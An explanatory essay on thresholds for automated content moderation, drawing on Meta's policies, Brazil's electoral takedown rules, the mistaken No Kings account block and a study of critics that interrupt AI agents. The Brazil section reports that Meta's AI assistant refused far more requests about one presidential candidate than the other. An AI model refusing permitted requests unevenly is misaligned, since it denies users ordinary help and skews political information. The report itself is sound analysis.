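On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". Automatic scanning would focus on illegal and very serious violations, and Meta would wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. The company also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, notes that Meta's announcement repeated a familiar estimate that automated moderation gets 10 to 20% of its decisions wrong. Kayyali thinks these errors are very unlikely to fall evenly on all users. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2020, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. That figure comes from a different classifier and period, but it shows how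 far the error rate for one language can be from the average.

In the worked example, raising the threshold from 40% to 80% in an ordinary week spares 800 harmless comments but leaves 1,200 more hateful ones visible. Whether this is an improvement depends, as it did in 2023, on how harmful it is to leave up a hateful comment compared with removing a harmless one. A higher everyday threshold also changes how far a company should lower it in the next crisis. If Meta now wants 95% certainty, and the odds that a comment is hateful rise sixfold, the equivalent threshold on the old scores is about 76%. Going back to 40% would be a much more drastic policy than it was in 2023.

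Relying on user reports delays removal, because somebody has to see a post before reporting it. Most removals around the 2020 election already came too late to prevent much engagement.

Meta also said it had begun using large language models to check some content before acting on it. This could help in cases like the hospital video if the model processes the caption as well as the images, because it would add information missing from the first score. Kayyali warns that such models can reproduce the same social biases as older ones. If they also handle Palestinian Arabic badly, their agreement with a classifier would be little evidence that the classifier was right.

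### A fake video in the next war

Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war in June 2025. Israel had been designated under Meta's crisis protocol since October 2023, and Meta added Iran when the fighting began. This time Meta did not change its automated systems and judged posts with its "existing models and thresholds", according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. It is unclear from that phrase whether the 2023 threshold cuts were still in force.

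On the third day of the war, a Facebook page in the Philippines that posed as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's systems never prioritized it for human review. A misinformation classifier flagged the video and sent it to outside fact-checkers the day it was posted, but they had more material than they could check and did not get to it.

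The Board ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It did not think the video was likely to cause imminent violence, which is Meta's test for removing misinformation. It considered a label enough to warn people looking for reliable news while missiles were falling. Some members also wanted Meta to stop recommending such videos.

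That label was Meta's mildest remedy, but only its in-house policy staff, the company's smallest group of reviewers, could apply it, and only after a person had escalated the post to them. When those staff examined the video, after the Board had taken the case, they decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

Labelling a genuine post does less harm than deleting it, so the cost-ratio rule would let a platform apply labels automatically on weaker evidence. If a wrong label did a tenth of the harm of an unlabelled fake, the threshold would be about 9%. But a wrong label can do more harm than that in a war. The Board described people dismissing authentic footage from Iran and Venezuela in 2026 as fabricated, and a mistaken "AI" label on a real bombing would support such claims. If the two errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. The Board asked Meta to invest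 in better detection, to label far more posts with help from its automated systems, and to publish how well its tools perform by language and country, with comparable figures from before and after the change.

The Board's questions also led Meta to investigate the people behind the page. It disabled three administrators' accounts for offences that included misrepresenting their identity and artificially inflating engagement, which removed the page and the video with it. Evidence about the accounts' behaviour was available before the war video appeared, and Meta could judge it without having to decide within hours whether a building in Haifa had fallen.

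## Brazil's takedown deadlines around election day

Meta had no deadline for dealing with the fake Haifa video, but in Brazil a court sets such deadlines. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections and judges disputes about them. In October 2022, between the two rounds of a presidential election, it gave platforms two hours to take down posts that it had ruled false, and one hour around polling day. In 2026 it also banned new AI-made images, video and audio of politicians in the last days before a vote. The 2022 deadlines start after a court has decided that a post must go, but platforms must judge for themselves which posts the 2026 ban covers, which is much harder.

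### The timetable

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.714* (2022) prohibits spreading claims that are known to be untrue, or gravely out of context, and that damage the integrity of the election, for example by misrepresenting how officials count votes. The judges passed it unanimously on 20 October, and it took effect on 24 October, six days before the runoff. The ban on AI content comes from TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which the judges approved in March, seven months before the next presidential election.

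| Period | What the platform must remove | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| From 24 October 2022 | Posts named in a court order | 2 hours |
| 28 October to 2 November 2022 (two days before the runoff to three days after) | Posts named in a court order | 1 hour |
| 48 hours before the vote to 24 hours after, 2022 | Paid election ads named in a court order | 1 hour |
| 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after, 2026 | New AI-made or AI-altered content that uses a candidate or public figure, with or without a court order | "Immediate" removal |

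In 2022, the court decided whether a post was false, so platforms did not have to. It issued a reasoned decision ordering the platform to remove the content at a specific web address. Its standard was stated in words, not as a probability. A platform that missed the deadline owed between R$100,000 and R$150,000 (roughly $19,000 to $28,000) for every further hour. If it kept disobeying orders, the court's president could block access to the whole service for up to 24 hours, doubling the length of the block for each later offence. The court could also temporarily suspend accounts that habitually published falsehoods about the election.

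The court's president, acting alone, could extend a full-court ruling to identical copies at other web addresses. This saved time because the judges did not have to deliberate again on each of the many copies of a popular falsehood.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes, then the TSE's president, justified the rules by citing the volume of complaints. The court was receiving an average of 506 reports of election disinformation a day, 992% more than usual, which implies a normal rate of about 46. Almost half of the reports it passed to platforms had arrived in the twelve days after the first round. These figures count complaints, not proven falsehoods, so they measure the court's workload better than the base rate of disinformation.

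The 506 reports a day averaged about 21 an hour. If each took 15 minutes, five or six people on duty at any time could have handled them all, and several platforms shared the work. Reports come in bursts, so more people would have been needed, but the two-hour deadline for named addresses did not by itself require a platform to remove posts automatically.

### What an hour is worth

Suppose that the number of new views a post gets each hour halves every h hours. After t hours, the share of its total audience still to come is

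2^(−t/h)

and removing the post at that point prevents that share.

| Audience halves every | Removed after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 hours | 93% | 86% | 16% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 97% | 94% | 50% | 1% |

The nine-hour row roughly describes the Facebook news posts that Goldstein and colleagues studied, which typically gained 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. The formula predicts that removing a post after 21 hours, the typical delay before the Capitol attack, prevents 20% of its engagement, close to the researchers' estimate of 21%.

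The TSE's earlier deadline was 24 hours, according to the Brazilian news site Brasil de Fato. For a post with a nine-hour half-life, cutting the deadline to two hours raises the share of views prevented from 16% to 86%, and cutting it to one hour adds only seven points. For a post with a 30-minute half-life, the one-hour deadline prevents four times as many views as the two-hour one, but three-quarters of the views still occur within that hour.

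The formula treats a post's audience as fading steadily from the start, but some posts spread differently. The AI-generated video of a Texas Senate candidate, for instance, reached most of its audience only after 12 hours, so removing it after ten would have prevented far more views than the formula suggests. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, studied the European Union's 24-hour limit with a model in which each share makes further shares more likely. They found that removal within that time can still reduce the harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter.

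A bigger problem for the court is that its deadline starts when the platform receives an order, but people start seeing the post as soon as it is published. Suppose it takes ten hours for someone to notice a post, complain and obtain a ruling, and the half-life of the post's views is nine hours. A 24-hour deadline then prevents 7% of the views, a two-hour deadline 40% and a one-hour deadline 43%. If the ruling came after five hours instead of ten and platforms still had two hours to comply, the figure would be 58%. Once the deadline is down to two hours, a faster ruling therefore prevents more views than a shorter deadline.

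The one-hour rule makes more sense close to the vote, because only views before the polls close can change a vote. Suppose someone publishes a false post six hours before the polls close and the order arrives immediately. With a nine-hour half-life, removal after one hour prevents 80% of the views that could affect a vote, and removal after two hours prevents 61%. If the post appears three hours before the polls close, the figures are 64% and 31%.

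After the vote, the danger is that people will reject the result. Moraes's written reasons also mention this, so the one-hour deadline stayed in force for three more days. The danger lasted longer than that, and on 8 January 2023 supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Brazil's Congress, its Supreme Federal Court and the presidential palace.

### The challenge in the Supreme Federal Court

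Brazil's Prosecutor-General challenged the resolution on 21 October 2022, the day after the TSE passed it. According to *Office of the Prosecutor-General v. TSE Resolution No. 23.714/2022*, a case analysis from Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression, the Prosecutor-General argued that only Congress could create such prohibitions and fines, that the ban on "gravely decontextualized" claims could restrict legitimate criticism, and that suspending accounts amounted to prior restraint. The Prosecutor-General also objected to letting the TSE's president extend rulings alone.

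The TSE replied that the scale, speed and organised nature of the falsehoods had made the measures necessary. In December 2023, the Supreme Federal Court agreed and upheld the whole resolution. Justice Edson Fachin, who wrote the leading opinion, pointed to the delay between discovering a falsehood and being able to remove it. Congress was still debating bills on false news, and Fachin held that the TSE could not wait for new laws during an election.

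The half-life table supports the point about speed. Even a quick ordinary lawsuit, with an order within a week, would prevent only about 1% of the views of a post with a half-life of a day, and practically none for posts with shorter half-lives. A decision about a viral falsehood in the last week of a campaign therefore has to be rushed to be effective.

Fachin's way of weighing the harm is less convincing. He wrote that "the potential harm to the integrity of the electoral process is immeasurable". If an operator treats the harm of a false negative as unlimited, the cost-ratio rule gives a threshold of zero, and the operator should remove every doubtful post. The resolution avoided this in practice by requiring a reasoned ruling on each piece of content.

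Fachin also rejected the charge of censorship, on the grounds that judges act only after publication and only during the electoral period. He wrote that the resolution did not authorise suspending internet providers or messaging services, although its fifth article allows the TSE's president to cut off access to a platform that repeatedly disobeys. The judges disagreed over that article. Moraes, who had drafted the resolution as head of the TSE, also sits on the Supreme Federal Court and voted to uphold it.

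Justice André Mendonça agreed with most of the judgment but voted to strike down the powers to suspend accounts and to block platforms. Removing a post penalises what a person has already said, but suspending an account also silences everything its owner would have said next, most of which may be lawful. A wrongful suspension has a much higher C_fp than a wrongful removal, so under the cost-ratio rule suspending an account needs stronger evidence, and blocking a platform used by millions needs far stronger evidence still. Mendonça thought these two powers came close to prior restraint, and that Congress should be mainly responsible for rules this broad.

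Mendonça was on the TSE when it unanimously passed the 2026 resolution, which deals with part of this objection. A judge who suspends an account must now say how long the suspension will last. Courts may permanently remove only fake or automated accounts that have repeatedly been used to commit electoral crimes or spread claims the courts have already found false.

### The 2026 ban and who decides

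Since 2024 the TSE has required campaigns to label content they make or alter with AI. From 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, the 2026 resolution also bars anyone from posting, reposting or paying to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the rule, wanted to keep unwelcome surprises out of the most critical period of the election.

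The ban is sensible in two ways. It depends on how somebody made an image, not whether its message is false, so a court does not have to establish the truth about a politician over a weekend. Its text also sets when it ends, 24 hours after the vote. But it forbids a labelled and obviously satirical cartoon as firmly as a fake confession. Fakes that appeared before the 72 hours began are outside the ban on new content, though other rules may still apply.

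Platforms must remove banned content, including false claims that discredit the voting system, on their own initiative as well as on a court's order. They share legal liability for AI content that breaks the rules if they fail to take it down immediately. The same applies to copies "identical or substantially equivalent" to content a court has already ordered them to remove, once they know of the decision.

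If a complainant in court cannot prove that a video is fake, the judge can reverse the burden of proof. The person responsible for the video must then show how and at what stages AI contributed to it, and that its information is true. Someone whose post a platform has removed can appeal to the platform or ask a court to restore it, but must show that the post was lawful. The provisions on these appeals set no deadline for a response.

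These rules give a platform a strong reason to remove posts automatically. Suppose that a missed post costs the platform R$100,000 in penalties and a wrongful removal costs it R$100 in complaints and lost advertising. Its cost-ratio threshold is then 100/(100 + 100,000), or about 0.1%, compared with 20% for a society that thinks a missed post is four times as bad as a wrongful removal. The platform's calculation leaves out most of the harm of a wrongful removal because the poster and the audience bear nearly all of it. In 2022 the hourly fines applied only to addresses that a court had named, so a platform gained nothing by guessing which other posts were banned. A duty to find banned posts without a court order gives it a reason to guess, and the requirement to act "immediately" leaves no time for human review, for which platforms already lacked staff.

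In July 2026 the TSE ordered platforms with more than 5 million users in Brazil to file compliance plans by 16 August, with measurable indicators of how they would meet their duties. Before the election, Rechmann and Ramalho (2026) argued in *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos* that platforms might remove posts preventively to show that they were efficient. Martins (2026) reported in *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?* that a platform without a plan could lose the right to run political ads and come under the court's direct supervision. Andressa Michelotti, a political scientist whom Martins interviewed, hypothesized that with small moderation teams, "removing is easier than keeping content online".

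### October 2026

The ban first applied around the first round of voting on 4 October. That day Meta said the ban was why posts by government ministers and activists had been removed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz que veto do TSE a imagem de IA derrubou posts* (2026). The company advised users to check their files for signs of AI with C2PA Verify, a tool that reads the record some software attaches to an image to show how it was made. This suggests, but does not prove, that Meta's systems were relying on such records.

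A record of that kind fits the rule poorly because it can show that AI contributed to an image, but not whether the image uses a politician's face or voice. If only one in ten marked posts used either, a filter that removed every marked post would be wrong nine times out of ten. It would also miss many of the fakes that the TSE most wanted to stop, because a forger can take a screenshot, which doesn't carry the original file's record.

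The newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* (Estadão) says that Instagram removed at least 31 of its election posts during the 96-hour ban, including posts about opinion polls and newly elected deputies. Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Estadão acusa Meta de censura nas redes e aciona TSE; entenda* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the removals to improper use of AI. Estadão denied using any synthetic voice, image or statement of a politician. Its staff lay out posts in the design program Canva but say they do not generate the content with AI. If that is right, all 31 removals were false positives, though nobody independent seems to have checked them. Estadão asked the TSE to forbid further removals of its journalism and to require human review before any removal. It wanted an answer before the runoff on 25 October, according to *Brazil Newspaper Asks Court to Stop Meta* (Morales, 2026).

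Wider counts are less precise. *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem* (Melo, 2026) describes a survey by CTRL+Z that documented more than a thousand restrictions and bans on Meta's platforms in the first half of October, 22% of them without any explanation from Meta. The survey covers removals for every reason, and an error rate cannot be calculated from it without the number of correct removals. *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026) reports that President Lula's campaign also complained after Meta briefly barred its page from running ads.

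Platforms also missed content they should have caught. On the day of the first round, monitors found illegal political ads still online, along with scams that imitated the TSE and told people they could vote over the internet, as Melo reported in *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação* (2026). A lower threshold for AI images does not help catch false ads made without AI, and people fooled by a fake voting website can lose their vote.

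Spagnuolo's *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (2026) counted more than 9,500 court cases about disinformation and digital campaigning by the first round, up from 3,400 in the same period of 2022. By 22 October the TSE had a record 804 actions in the final stretch of the runoff, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). If rulings take longer as cases pile up, a takedown deadline that starts only after the ruling prevents less harm.

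The TSE also began to order human review. On 23 October, two days before the runoff, a judge told Meta to have a person review a video it had taken off Instagram, and gave Meta and X 24 hours to explain how they were distributing political material (iG, *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material*, 2026). The judges met the platforms and asked them for more staff and equal treatment of the candidates (Maia, *Sem citar ‘Exército do Lula’, TSE diz que não determinou derrubada*, 2026). The court also had to state that it had not ordered the removal of a WhatsApp channel. When platforms remove posts both on orders and on their own initiative, the public can't easily tell who decided on a removal.

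The most detailed record of compliance comes from a case that Lula's coalition brought against Meta, in which the TSE gave the company seventeen orders to carry out before the end of the runoff. In the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze concluded after the vote that Meta had met some orders fully, others late and many only in part. One of the partly met orders required people to review automated restrictions on the candidates' ad accounts. About a fifth of the entries in Meta's report on suspended ads were incomplete. Meta's data also showed that its AI assistant had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before the company corrected it. Bellizze found no proof that Meta had meant to favour anyone, and proposed a fine of R$7.5 million (about $1.5 million) for nine days of delay and incomplete compliance.

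### Deadlines for putting posts back

The half-life formula also applies to wrongful removals. If an automatic filter removes a harmless post as soon as it appears, and the platform restores it t hours later, the post loses a fraction 1 − 2^(−t/h) of its audience, unless readers who missed it come back. With a half-life of nine hours, a post loses 84% of its audience if it is restored after a day and 14% if it is restored after two hours. A post about newly elected deputies gets hardly any new readers after a day.

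This weakens the usual case for removing first and reviewing afterwards. If harmless and harmful posts lose their audience at the same speed, a wrongful block does the same share of its harm during the review as a missed post would, so the ordinary cost-ratio threshold applies. Calling a removal temporary therefore does not justify a lower threshold unless the review is fast enough to restore the post before it loses most of its audience. A rule giving platforms two hours to answer an appeal in the last days of a campaign, with an hourly fine for lateness, would treat the two errors more equally. It would also require more reviewers, which the judges were already asking platforms to provide.

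For paid posts, a court can sometimes order the platform to replace the lost audience. The TSE ordered Meta to make up for undelivered advertising that Lula's coalition had bought, and Bellizze found that Meta had done so. Such an order helps a candidate only if the company complies before the polls close. Ordinary users and newspapers that post without paying have no contract to enforce.

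## The mistaken block of the No Kings account in October 2026

On the afternoon of Saturday 17 October 2026, eight days before Brazil's runoff, Instagram's automated systems mistakenly hid the account of the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Donald Trump. Meta restored the page after about 90 minutes and apologised. A false positive that short would hardly matter on most days, but the coalition's supporters were holding nearly 3,000 events around the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections of 3 November.

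### Four hours on a Saturday

The No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg two days later that the page had vanished at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time and reappeared at 3:03 p.m., when Meta admitted the error by email. It said administrators could not get back into the account or post until 5:41 p.m. The coalition also asked why the #NoKings hashtag had stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon, which the loss of a single account would not explain.

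If the events ran from noon to 5 p.m., the page was hidden for 31% of that time, and the organisers could not post for 70% of it. Being unable to post may have been worse, because once the page was back, followers could read the morning's posts but the coalition could not use it to announce a change of meeting place or correct a rumour.

### Two explanations

*Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) quotes both of Meta's explanations. Just after 6 p.m., Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings. The coalition replied that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours.

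The next day Stone gave a different cause, saying Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts at about four times the usual volume. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), a Bloomberg report, confirms that he made both statements and adds that he did not say which tool it was, who was running it or why. The second explanation is at least consistent with the coalition's objection, since reading creates no posts. Outsiders cannot check it without the enforcement logs, which the coalition asked Meta to release.

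If the second explanation is right, the system treated a burst of reading as a sign of a hostile bot. The strength of that sign depends on the date. Suppose that a hostile bot controls 1 in 1,000 accounts on any given day, and that half of those accounts produce a burst like this. Suppose also that an honest account produces one on 1 in 1,000 ordinary days, but on 1 in 20 days of action, when staff use software to follow thousands of posts. About 33% of bursts on an ordinary day then come from hostile bots. On a day of action, about 1% do, or 9% if hostile bots are ten times as common that day. With a cost ratio of 4, and so a threshold of 20%, Meta should block the account on the ordinary day but not on the day of action, even if a wrongful block did no more harm than usual.

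Meta could also have taken the milder step of slowing or refusing the tool's requests while leaving the page visible. Hiding the page punished followers who had nothing to do with the requests.

According to Stone, an automated review found the mistake about an hour after the suspension. Meta could perhaps have run that review before hiding the page, unless the review relied on evidence that arrived later, such as the burst dying down.

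### The charge of political bias

Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship". Legum listed other recent Meta "errors" that affected critics of Trump, including the suspension of Albanian groups protesting a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Legum also described Meta's donations to Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom, and asked whether the administration had contacted the company about No Kings. Meta did not answer that question.

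These cases do not establish a motive. Legum selected them, and without a count of similar errors against Trump's supporters, they cannot show that the errors favor one side. Five Democratic senators also asked Meta about contacts with the administration, but IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026) notes that their letter does not establish that the administration directed the shutdown. McSherry's *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (2026), an article for the digital rights group EFF, reports that Meta denies deliberate interference in this case and in Brazil.

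The Brazilian dispute had begun a week earlier, on 10 October, when President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The campaign said Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts and that Instagram had mistranslated a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner as one calling him a future president. On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined R$500,000 (about $98,000) a day.

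Meta blamed unrelated faults, anti-fraud measures and legal compliance, according to ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026). Meta said one fault froze the view counts of Instagram videos in more than 100 countries, without affecting how widely the videos spread. A one-day fault disrupted a tool for making ads from existing posts. A loophole in the AI assistant's rules made it refuse some requests for images of Lula while still producing images of Bolsonaro for another day. Morales's *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (2026) reports that Meta also said about 70% of the measures on Lula's accounts had followed court orders.

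Other evidence fits that account less well. In leaked messages, Meta staff acknowledged that the company had restricted Lula's accounts, although its engineers blamed system failures. *Leaked Meta Files Show Lula Glitches Persist* (Morales, 2026) describes a CTRL+Z report alleging that some faults had hit only Lula's Instagram and that six high-priority issues were still open on 19 October. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which a purely technical cause would not obviously produce. The judge nevertheless found no proof of intent. Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes, so any loss of reach did not change the winner, though it might have in a slightly closer election.

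The court's order in effect set a higher removal threshold for particular accounts and dates. With the R$100,000 penalty for a missed post assumed in the last section, it is worth a platform's while to remove anything with a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If a wrongful restriction instead brings one day's fine of R$500,000, the threshold rises to 500,000/(500,000 + 100,000), or 83%. The higher threshold covered two presidential candidates until the end of the runoff, but the 0.1% threshold still applied to a newspaper whose posts Meta had removed.

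### The same 90 minutes on two days

The coalition has not published its traffic, so the figures here are assumptions. On an ordinary day, the account gets 96,000 views, spread evenly over 16 waking hours. On the day of action, it gets ten times as many, half of them between noon and 5 p.m. Three-quarters of the people who find the page missing on an ordinary day return later and lose nothing. On the day of action, only a quarter return in time, because directions to a rally are useless after it ends.

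| | Ordinary day | Day of action |
|---|---|---|
| Views due during the 90 minutes | 9,000 | 144,000 |
| Share lost for good | 25% | 75% |
| Views lost for good | 2,250 | 108,000 |
| Lost per minute | 25 | 1,200 |

The same error does 48 times as much harm on the day of action. The busier hours account for a factor of 16 and the lack of a second chance for a factor of 3. The figure could be lower, since supporters had other sources of information, including the coalition's own Threads account.

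If a missed hostile bot is four times as bad as a wrongful block on an ordinary day, the threshold for blocking is 20%. If a wrongful block is 48 times as bad on the day of action and a missed bot is no worse, the threshold rises to 48/(48 + 4), or 92%. But a hijacker would probably do more damage that day too, such as by giving followers the wrong voting dates. If the harm of a missed hijacking rises tenfold, the threshold is 55%. If it also rises 48-fold, the threshold stays at 20%. The date is therefore a reason to look harder before acting, but not to exempt an account from enforcement, because both errors do more harm that day while a reviewer's time costs the same as before.

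An average error rate doesn't show how much harm each error does. Wallace, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people. Suppose that one wrongful block in 100 falls on a day when it does 48 times the usual harm. That block would account for about a third of all the harm from wrongful blocks, and preventing it would reduce harm more than cutting errors by 13% everywhere.

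### Cross-check and who gets it

Meta already has a programme, cross-check, that gives selected accounts human review before it acts against them. In a statement on 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said Meta can use it to protect important civic groups from decisions that could severely damage participation in a major political event. They said it was unclear why No Kings was not on the list, and that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. They also thought Meta should have referred its action against Lula's ad accounts, taken under its fraud rules, to an internal team of experts. The statement does not specify whether cross-check covers suspensions by network security systems, which look for bots rather than forbidden posts.

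The objection to such lists is that they protect people who are already powerful. The coalition raised this in its letter, asking how Meta's "whitelist protocols" treat Trump and his allies compared with civil society groups. *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* (DeFrank, 2026) reports that on the day of the block the coalition had demanded that nothing similar happen again "to any account".

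The bias follows from the costs in the first section. At those costs, if half the harm is done while the reviewer decides, review is worthwhile for scores between 5% and 30%. For an account with ten times the audience, and ten times the harm from either error, the range widens to between 0.5% and 33%. For an account with a tenth of the audience, review is never worthwhile. An operator who minimises total harm will therefore unintentionally favour prominent accounts.

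Setting the threshold by date as well as by account corrects part of this. A local organiser's page that is not worth a reviewer's time in August may have ten times as much at stake on the day of the march, which puts it back in the 5% to 30% range. The extra work could be manageable. If each of the 3,000 events had its own account and 1 in 20 triggered the security system, reviewers would have 150 cases. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, or five people for the five hours of the events. They would need some help if the cases arrived together.

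For the list to be fair, Meta would have to publish the criteria and apply them to every party's events, and each entry would have to expire when its event ended. Giving listed accounts extra review is easier to defend than letting them post what others can't. In 2023, Meta let cross-check accounts post hostage footage that it deleted from everyone else's accounts, which meant they were under a different rule. A hijacker who registered a fake event would gain only a few more minutes from extra review.

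### How fast an appeal has to be

The coalition asked for human review of every automated action on midterm content within one hour. In Brazil, Meta promised that a person would review any automatic block on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts within two hours, according to ABC News' *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026). Neither deadline would have helped No Kings much. The page was back after 93 minutes, within the two-hour limit, and a one-hour limit would have shortened the block by at most 33 minutes, about a third.

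Reviewing before blocking works better. Suppose a review takes ten minutes. Waiting for it lets a hostile bot do harm for those ten minutes, whereas blocking first wrongly blocks an honest account for the same time. This is the first section's comparison for provisional action. With the probabilities above, waiting is the better choice on an ordinary day unless the bot does more than twice as much harm per minute as a wrongful block. On the day of action, when only 1% of bursts come from hostile bots, the threshold rises to about 100 times as much.

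Most users have no such guarantee before or after a block. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they have up to 180 days to appeal a suspension before it becomes permanent, and that most reviews finish much sooner. In June, the Oversight Board (2026) called for appeals in which users can give written reasons and people review the borderline cases first. If the appeal form also asked for the time of any upcoming event, a group with an event that afternoon could be moved to the front of the queue. A reviewer who lifted the block could then restore the page and the administrators' access together.

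## Interrupting AI agents in the middle of a task

The No Kings account still had its posts when its mistaken block was lifted. Interrupting an AI agent may have more lasting effects, because a warning or forced retry becomes part of the record the agent works from and can lead it to abandon a correct answer. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built a program that accurately predicted agents' failures and let it interrupt them, and the agents did worse on most tasks.

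### An accurate predictor and worse results

The agents ran on three open models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They worked on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts; 30 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that use tools and the web; and 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as the predictor, or critic, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs on HotPotQA and GAIA, labelling each step by whether its run eventually succeeded. On new tasks of the same kinds, the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a step from a failed run a higher risk score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. It was not trained on ALFWorld.

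When the critic's estimated probability of failure was above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and made it try again (rollback), or kept the action and added a message asking the agent to reconsider (append). The system could intervene up to three times per task. The team tested each method with both raw and calibrated scores, for a total of four versions.

| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Best version with critic | Worst version with critic |
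|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

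No version did better than the agents alone on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax's performance fell sharply on both. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, and only Qwen's 2.8-point gain was statistically significant.

### Rescued runs and broken runs

Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks when nothing interrupts it. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of the successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

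p·r − (1−p)·d

so the intervention helps only if

p > d/(d+r)

In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own. With the critic, it got 7 of the other 42 right but 11 of the 58 wrong. That makes r 17% and d 19%, so intervention would raise accuracy only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time on its own. It failed 42% of the time, and intervention left it with four fewer correct answers.

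In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the critic's interventions disrupted 56% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded (d) and rescued 12% of those that would have failed (r). At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent would fail more than 82% of the time without it. The agent failed 89% of the time, so there were few successes to disrupt, and the success rate rose by almost 5 percentage points.

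The condition follows from arithmetic and holds for any intervention, but the measured rates are less certain. Vasudev and colleagues say MiniMax lost 7.3 runs for each one rescued, but their appendix lists 62 broken runs and 61 rescued ones. It also lists more rescues than breakages for Qwen and GLM on the two benchmarks where both models did worse. The success rates are a better guide than these pooled counts.

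### Why a different threshold didn't help

An operator might suspect from these results that 0.6 was the wrong threshold. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for Qwen on HotPotQA, using rollback.

| Threshold | No critic | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 57% | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The main experiment found 54.7% at a threshold of 0.6, so differences of a few points between settings mean little. Still, all six results are below 57%. Interrupting at random, as often as the critic did, gave 49%, and a rule that allowed interruptions only after the fifth step gave 53%. Most of the critic's accuracy therefore had no practical use.

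The cost-ratio rule assumes that acting on a true case prevents the harm, but here it usually achieved nothing. Even a perfect predictor, which interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, would have raised Qwen's success to just 64.7%, rescuing about 18% of its failures. The threshold determines which runs the critic interrupts, but it doesn't make interrupting more effective. If an intervention rescues nothing, d/(d+r) is 100%, and the best threshold is one the system never reaches.

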